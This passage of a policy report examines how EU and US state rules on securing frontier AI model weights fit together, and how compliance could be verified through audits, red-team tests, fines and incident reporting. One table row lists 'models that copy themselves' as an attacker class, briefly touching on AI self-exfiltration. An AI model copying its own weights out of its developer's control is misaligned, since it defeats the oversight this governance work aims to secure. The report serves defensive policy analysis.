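Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue has signed the EU code. In March 2027 it finishes training a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In September it begins selling access through an app, but it never lets anyone download the weights. Combining EU and California duties in this example is realistic. OpenAI uses one framework for both, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, with an Irish company responsible for the EU duties and a US company for the California duties.

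The developer could start with a confidential internal plan that lists the attackers it expects, every system that holds weights, and the controls on each system. It would then base its documents for regulators and the public on this plan. Where the rules differ, the plan would follow the strictest one.

| Subject | Strictest rule | What the developer does | Document that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
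| Attackers to plan for | EU code | Protects against roughly OC3 outsiders, insiders and models that copy themselves | Model Report to the AI Office |
| Public description | New York | Describes "in detail" how it handles weight security | Published framework, which can also serve California |
| Theft that injures nobody | EU code | Reports within five days | Incident report to the AI Office |
| Theft that causes injury | New York and Illinois | Reports within 72 hours | Incident reports to the states, with a copy adapted for the AI Office |
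| Outside audit | Illinois, from 2028 | Hires an independent auditor every year | Audit report |

An internal deadline of 72 hours would cover both kinds of theft, except where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, when the states require a report within 24 hours. The published framework wouldn't satisfy the EU code by itself, because it doesn't have to state the security goal or explain how the protections meet it. The Model Report wouldn't satisfy the states, because the public doesn't see it in full.

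The developer's lawyers would then have to decide how much of the EU security goal to publish. California could enforce the goal only if it appeared in the published framework, not just in the Model Report. A cautious company would therefore give the AI Office an ambitious version and the public a modest one, even though its staff follow a single plan. The two versions would still have to be consistent. If the Model Report showed that 400 researchers could read the weights while the framework promised access for "a small group", an employee who had seen both could report the discrepancy to California's attorney general.

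Because of the September launch, the developer has to give the AI Office its Model Report. Its EU security commitment continues because nobody can download the weights. The weights would also still be nonpublic under the FRONTIER Act, so the duty under that Act would continue too. The Hiroshima code's advice on secure storage applies to the weights of advanced AI systems whether or not a model is on sale.

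Under the state laws and the White House and Seoul promises, a company could argue that the weights of a model it sells are no longer "unreleased". This wouldn't save it much money, since the EU code would still require it to protect them. But if a court accepted the argument, the company could remove the models it sells from its public framework. California would then have no promise to enforce for those models, whose weights may be stored on thousands of servers. The company could avoid the dispute by stating in its framework that it protects all weights the public can't download.

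If a rival publishes the weights of a clearly better model in December, the developer's EU commitment on weight security ends for its own model. In California and New York, the developer must still follow its framework unless it publishes a weaker one and justifies the change.

### Three ways to bring the rules together

Under mutual recognition, each government accepts compliance with the other's rules as compliance with its own. California's law already allows a narrow version, in which the state can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that developers may follow instead of the state's. Recognition is harder for security requirements than for incident reporting. The AI Office couldn't treat a California framework as proof of adequate protection, because a company can comply with California's law even if its framework describes poor protection. California could more easily accept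 parts of an EU report, but there would still need to be a version the public could read.

About 30 countries accept one another's security certificates for products such as firewalls and smart cards under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Since 2014, this recognition has generally covered only the first two of seven assurance levels, although it can extend to the fourth where countries have written a joint specification. Mutual recognition for weight security would probably also be limited to the lower levels. Up to about SL3, where testers can imitate the attackers, one country's assessment could be useful to another. At SL4 and above, each government would want its own experts to inspect the developer's defences, but the developer would want to show them to as few foreign officials as possible.

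A shared technical standard would fit into the existing rules with almost no new legislation. The state laws require developers to explain how they use international standards, and developers must do the same in the EU Model Report. The Hiroshima code encourages companies to help develop such standards, and the Seoul signatories promised to take them into account. A good standard for weights would therefore affect developers under all four texts as soon as it was published. It could define classes of attacker and list default controls for each, while each government decided which class developers had to withstand. However, a standard that covers every kind of AI system can end up calling only for "proportionate" protection of weights, as ETSI's baseline does.

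Common reporting is the easiest to start because the OECD's questionnaire already exists. Microsoft's Amanda Craig told the OECD (2025) that it could help align organisations on new reporting expectations. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) also describes significant overlap between the frameworks the company deals with. But reports have no legal effect elsewhere. The OECD warns that taking part doesn't count as compliance with any other framework. The questionnaire would become more useful if frontier developers had to choose from fixed answers to a question such as this invented one:

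> What is the most capable class of attacker your weight protections are designed to stop: OC1, OC2, OC3, OC4, OC5, or none in particular?

The answer would reveal little to a thief, and readers could quickly compare companies. A company could exaggerate, but California's ban on misleading statements would discourage that.

Of the three, the shared standard would do the most for security, because it would give governments something specific to recognise and companies something specific to report. It would also take the longest, whereas the OECD could add a better question at its next revision.

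### The case against harmonising early

The history of the word "unreleased" is the best argument for waiting to adopt shared security levels. The word entered the White House promises in July 2023, and within three years it was in the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments, the OECD questionnaire and three state laws. Governments adopted the same word before anyone had settled what it meant, and every new text made it harder to replace. A mistake in a shared security level would be much harder still to correct.

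Aligning rules can also weaken them. When New York matched its incident rules to California's, it gave up early reports of unauthorised access to weights. An international agreement would need support from governments that disagree much more than those two states. Brookings thinks the US government may support voluntary cooperation but opposes formal global governance of AI, so a binding agreement reached soon would probably be vague. Companies could then cite it against stricter national rules.

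Supporters of waiting also argue that different rules show lawmakers what works. This is less convincing here because most leading developers fall under both the EU and the state rules, so if their security improves, nobody will be able to tell which rule was responsible. The example of the invented developer also shows that large companies can handle the current differences with one plan and several documents. Harmonising the rules would save them some legal work but wouldn't make their weights much safer.

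Delaying alignment is also risky. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* argues that allies pursuing national AI strategies are missing chances to cooperate on dangers such as stolen weights, which no G7 country can manage alone. Starting early also matters because chips take a long time to design. If Europe and the United States eventually required incompatible security features in chips, developers might have to build separate clusters or choose the weaker design.

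Governments could reduce these costs by agreeing on definitions now and leaving the required levels for later. They could define protected weights as those the public can't download, use the same descriptions of the attacker classes, and count any known copying by an unauthorised person as a theft. Each government could still set its own minimum security level and raise it without asking the others.

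## Verifying and enforcing a security level

Setting a minimum level of weight security does little unless someone can check which developers meet it and act against those that don't. US regulators in other industries have worked on this problem for decades, with mixed success.

### What happened in other industries

In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked for lessons in how the US makes private organisations follow security standards. They count seven such compliance regimes, though their overview lists eight, covering chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear reactors, health records, payment cards, cloud services for government, and two kinds of defence and intelligence contractor. They also reviewed the literature and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, few of whom worked at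 AI companies at the time.

Every regime had four elements: a body with the authority and staff to run it, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. Where one element was weak, fewer organisations complied and more security gaps remained.

Without outside verification, basic security failures can go unnoticed. The US health department at first relied mainly on organisations' own assessments of how they protected patient data. When it began to audit a sample, it found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards. The rules cover more than a million organisations, but at one point the department had only 60 investigators. The Defense Department also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until 2019, when auditors checked a sample and found failures as basic as missing multifactor authentication. Many contractors now need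 an outside assessment to win a contract.

Outside checks can fail too. Payment-card certification relies partly on tools that scan a company's network for known flaws. Some of these tools missed such flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

The electricity industry had standards but no power to enforce them. Some companies didn't fully follow the voluntary rules, and in 2005, two years after a huge blackout, Congress authorised penalties. Enforcement powers can also expire. The government has been unable to enforce the chemical plant rules since their legal authority lapsed in 2023.

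These cases are good evidence against letting developers certify themselves. They are weaker evidence about which regime produces the most security, and Mitch and colleagues draw no firm conclusion on that question because organisations publish little about their actual security. AI would be easier to inspect than health care, because an agency with 60 investigators could visit every frontier developer several times a year.

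### Four models for AI developers

Mitch and colleagues use these lessons to sketch three compliance regimes for AI, and add a fourth model that relies on voluntary cooperation.

| Model | How it would work | Security | Likelihood of compliance | How well it limits the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new law lets an institute in the Commerce Department inspect and penalise developers | High | High | Low |
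| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to sell to federal agencies must pass an outside assessment | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards, accredits auditors and publishes who has passed | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Agencies share intelligence, test defences and help vet staff, but developers decide what to adopt | Low | Low | High |

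The first model would sort developers by the computing power they use for training. Those above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would face regular inspections and attacks by government testers, and would have to protect their weights against states. The second would extend FedRAMP and could start sooner, because it needs no new law. The third is a consortium that developers could choose to join, but members would have to accept its decisions. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is its closest real counterpart. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing such a body before Amodei publicly called for coordination in September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*.

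The ratings are the researchers' judgements, since nobody has tried any of the three regimes on AI developers. Some ratings also combine different things, such as how strict a regime is and whether companies can stay out of it. Authorisation for federal use is rated only "medium" for security because companies can stay out of it, although its top tier requires the equivalent of SL5. The government-enforced model is rated higher but aims only for SL3 and SL4. The burden of industry certification is also unclear, because the report's summary rates this model highly for limiting the burden, while a later chapter calls the burden moderate.

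The ranking for compliance is more convincing because it follows from who has to take part. Only the first model would bind a developer that doesn't want government contracts or a certificate. A government could still start with the second model, which would give assessors practice on real training clusters while Congress debated a law.

### How a verifier would proceed

Suppose a law requires developers to protect their weights well enough that an OC3 attacker would be unlikely to obtain them, and a verifier visits a company to check whether it complies.

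The verifier first sets the scope, meaning the models, buildings and systems that the verdict will cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an audit can mislead even when it is right about everything it examined. For example, an auditor who looks only at a company's public service would miss an exposed training cluster. Readers can see from a written scope what the auditor left out, but not whether those systems are safe. For weights, the scope should include every system that stores or can reach them.

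The next task is to list the copies. These include training snapshots and versions for particular customers, and there may also be copies in a data centre that a customer controls. The verifier can compare the company's register with its storage logs and its records of what each machine was computing. If a machine ran the model but isn't on the register, the register is wrong. This comparison can't find a copy that left no trace in the records, such as one on a disk in an engineer's drawer.

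Third, the verifier can inspect the controls by reading system settings, sampling the logs and interviewing staff. This can show that the controls exist and worked on the days sampled, but not that they are sufficient or will still be in place next month. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend automated monitoring between full audits.

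Testers then attack the system, ideally trying to steal a dummy file so that the real weights never leave. Stealing it proves that a route exists, but a failed attempt shows only that the testers found no route in the time available and under the rules they accepted. If those rules forbid bribery, for example, the test provides no evidence about whether bribery would work.

To judge this evidence against the stated attacker, the verifier has to go through RAND's 38 attack vectors and record which ones the testers tried, which ones the inspection covered and which ones the verifier is only assuming are closed. Two competent verifiers could still disagree, but a regulator could use their records to see which vectors they disagreed about.

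Finally, the verifier follows up on defects. Each defect needs a repair deadline and a second test, which can show that the company fixed it but not that the repair introduced no new defects.

How much to trust the result depends on the auditors' access. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which measure confidence in an audit rather than the strength of a company's security. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system and mostly use the model through its ordinary interface, so they would learn little about where the weights are. At the second level, they spend months and also review internal documents and conduct interviews across the company. Audits at both levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. The two highest levels are meant to catch deception, but they weren't yet feasible in January 2026.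 Until they are, a regulator needs whistleblowers and penalties for lying to the auditor.

### What ten failed attacks can prove

Ten teams attack the invented company independently, and all ten fail. If each attack had a probability *p* of success, the probability of ten failures would be (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>. For *p* = 26%, this is 0.74<sup>10</sup>, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the ten failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 26%, so the true rate could still be as high as one in four.

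Ruling out lower rates takes many more attacks. The costs below assume that each test uses the full budget of the attacker it imitates.

| Failed attacks in a row | Highest success rate still plausible | Cost at OC2 | Cost at OC3 | Cost at OC4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | $50,000 | $5 million | $50 million |
| 10 | 26% | $100,000 | $10 million | $100 million |
| 29 | 10% | $290,000 | $29 million | $290 million |
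| 59 | 5% | $590,000 | $59 million | $590 million |
| 299 | 1% | $3 million | $299 million | $3 billion |

If a law requires only that theft be "unlikely", the amount of testing needed to verify compliance depends on what that word means. Five failed attacks are enough if it means a chance below 50%, but the verifier needs 59 if it means below 5%. A rule that relies on such tests should therefore state a number and whether it applies to one attack or to a year. If five groups attack in a year and each has a 26% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78%.

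The calculation requires independent attacks. A verifier learns little more from ten attempts by one team along the same route than from one. AI agents could make repeated attacks much cheaper, but a hundred copies of the same agent would probably overlook the same weaknesses. Repairs and upgrades also change the system, so the results of last year's attacks may no longer count.

Most importantly, the result applies only to attackers as capable as the testers. Even 299 failures by lone professionals wouldn't show that a single OC4 operation would fail. At the higher levels, direct measurements of the design are often more informative. For example, an engineer can measure how fast data can leave a cluster. If a cap on that rate means that copying out a two-terabyte file would take 23 days, it limits every thief who uses the network, however skilled, unless the thief can disable the cap.

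### Who could stand in for a state

Government hackers are the closest substitute for a foreign intelligence agency when testing security. The National Security Agency, the armed forces and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) all have teams that test systems by attacking them. Mitch and colleagues note that some of these teams can use classified reports on how Chinese and Russian hackers work. Government teams can also spend longer on a test. One CISA team spent eight months on a single federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two to three months.

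Even these teams would fall short of a full OC4 operation, and they presumably wouldn't blackmail an engineer or plant a spy on the staff. Their time is also scarce, because demand for government testers is high and CISA lost some of its testers in early 2025.

Developers may not want to let testers in, since the testers could see trade secrets or find weaknesses that lead to more regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises, in which the company's defenders watch the testers' attack and adjust as it proceeds. This could build trust and fix many problems, but it wouldn't show whether the defenders would notice a real intruder, because they would already know about the attack.

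Government testers also have to be independent of politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at CAISSI (formerly CAISI) had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer that had fallen out with the administration might then distrust a bad verdict, and rivals of a favoured company might distrust a good one. Publishing the criteria before the tests would make bias for or against a developer easier to spot.

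### Auditors whom both sides can trust

An auditor who knows every weak point in a developer's defences is an attractive target for a foreign state, so auditors need vetting too. The options Mitch and colleagues discuss for vetting developers' staff would also suit auditors. The government could grant full security clearances, but only to US citizens, and the agency that handles them had a large backlog in 2025. It could instead run selected background checks without granting a clearance, which might let foreign auditors qualify but would need new legal authority. Auditors can also reduce the danger by reading the most sensitive material on site and showing it to only part of the team.

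Keeping auditors independent of the developer may be harder. Outside evaluators of AI models already face this problem. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. One idea under discussion would bar evaluators based inside one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but an evaluator with only one client has a strong incentive not to offend it. Another would have company employees watch the evaluators at work, which might make other staff less willing to speak openly.

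Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want a body that oversees auditors and can revoke their accreditation. Several of these authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and would gain from more auditing, but the safeguards would also restrict those organisations. A stronger rule would have a regulator assign the auditor and pay them from a levy on all developers, so that a company could no longer reward a favourable report with another contract.

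An evaluator's political reputation also matters. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned about AI risk. Such ties don't invalidate a finding that a server is unguarded, but a regulator that relied on auditors from one movement would make its decisions easier to dismiss.

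Illinois will require outside checks, and the FRONTIER Act would require them through its audits and IVOs. The EU code calls for outside security reviews only in some cases, although some people read the code and the AI Act as implying a need for independent auditors, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes outside assessments as a complement to companies' internal processes that can't replace them. That is true of daily security work, but companies still shouldn't judge their own compliance.

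### What the public should see

In September, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI took a similar position days later. But Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. Their concern about trade secrets is reasonable, but another source said that what companies consider secret can overlap with what outsiders need to know about a model's risks, which leads to arguments and redactions.

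Weight security has the same overlap. If an auditor finds an emergency account that bypasses the software guarding the weights, publishing the details before the repair would help a thief. But if the company deletes the finding, its report looks the same as that of a company without the flaw. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. The summary then has to contain enough to distinguish the two companies. A regulator could require a short statement such as this invented one:

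> Testers with OC3 resources made ten attempts and reached the weights in two. Three serious defects remain open, one of them for more than 90 days.

This discloses the company's failure to customers and lawmakers without showing a thief how to get in. The company might object that admitting to any open defect invites attacks, so the regulator could delay publication for a fixed period to allow repairs. The regulator should receive the full report immediately and settle disputes over redactions, because neither the company nor an auditor who depends on its fees is neutral.

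### Making developers repair what the verifier finds

Regulators in the regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied usually require a corrective plan before they punish anyone. The plan lists the defects and sets deadlines for repairing them. The government-enforced model for AI would, for example, allow 30 days for critical failures and 90 for moderate ones, with monthly meetings to check progress. Starting with repairs makes sense because a fine doesn't make weights safer. But 30 days is a long time if a thief could copy the weights in under three minutes, so the plan should also require a temporary measure, such as disconnecting the cluster the same day.

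Fines give companies a reason to keep to the plan. In the same model, critical violations would cost $10 million plus, for instance, $5 million a day until the company fixed them. The researchers would limit total fines to a share of annual revenue, such as 2%, to protect smaller companies. A developer with $2 billion in revenue would reach this cap of $40 million after six days and could then leave the violation unfixed without further fines. If it saved $300 million a year by dropping a security measure, as in the earlier invented example, the fine would be much smaller than the savings. At 2%, only a company with more than $15 billion in revenue could be fined more than it saved.

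Suspending training or releases could cost a developer far more than such a fine, so the threat is stronger. But a suspension, like the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, would protect the weights only if it came with security conditions. A regulator may also hesitate to order a suspension when thousands of customers depend on the model.

Withdrawing certification is easy for a regulator, but it works only if the company needs the certificate. A nuclear plant can't operate without its licence, while a contractor can give up classified work if the rules become too burdensome. An AI developer with mostly private customers is more like the contractor. The government might also be reluctant to withdraw certification if a federal agency relied heavily on the developer's model.

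### When penalties discourage reporting

A regulator learns about many intrusions only if the company reports them, and penalties can make it cheaper to stay silent. Suppose a company discovers that an intruder got in through a critical weakness. If it reports the intrusion, it must pay a $10 million fine for the weakness. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that the regulator finds out anyway and adds $500,000 for late reporting, the most that Mitch and colleagues suggest for a single delay. Silence therefore costs an average of $2.1 million (20% of $10.5 million). The company would report only if it thought the chance of discovery was above 95%.

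Other penalties also discourage honest reporting. In the government-enforced model, companies with repeated incidents may face more inspections, so a company that reports every intrusion could attract more scrutiny than one that hides them. Publishing the names of breached companies, as the US health department does for large breaches, also hurts companies that report honestly.

A regulator could reduce the fine for companies that report promptly. In this example, cutting it from $10 million to $1 million would make reporting cost less than concealment. Raising the penalty for concealment is harder because, with a 20% chance of discovery, the total fine would have to exceed $50 million, which is above the $40 million cap for a company with $2 billion in revenue. Protecting whistleblowers would also help by making discovery more likely.

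The discount shouldn't apply to a company that knew about the weakness and didn't fix it, or it would reward neglect. The rule also has to require companies to monitor for intrusions and the verifier to test that monitoring. Otherwise a company could avoid reporting intrusions by not looking for them.
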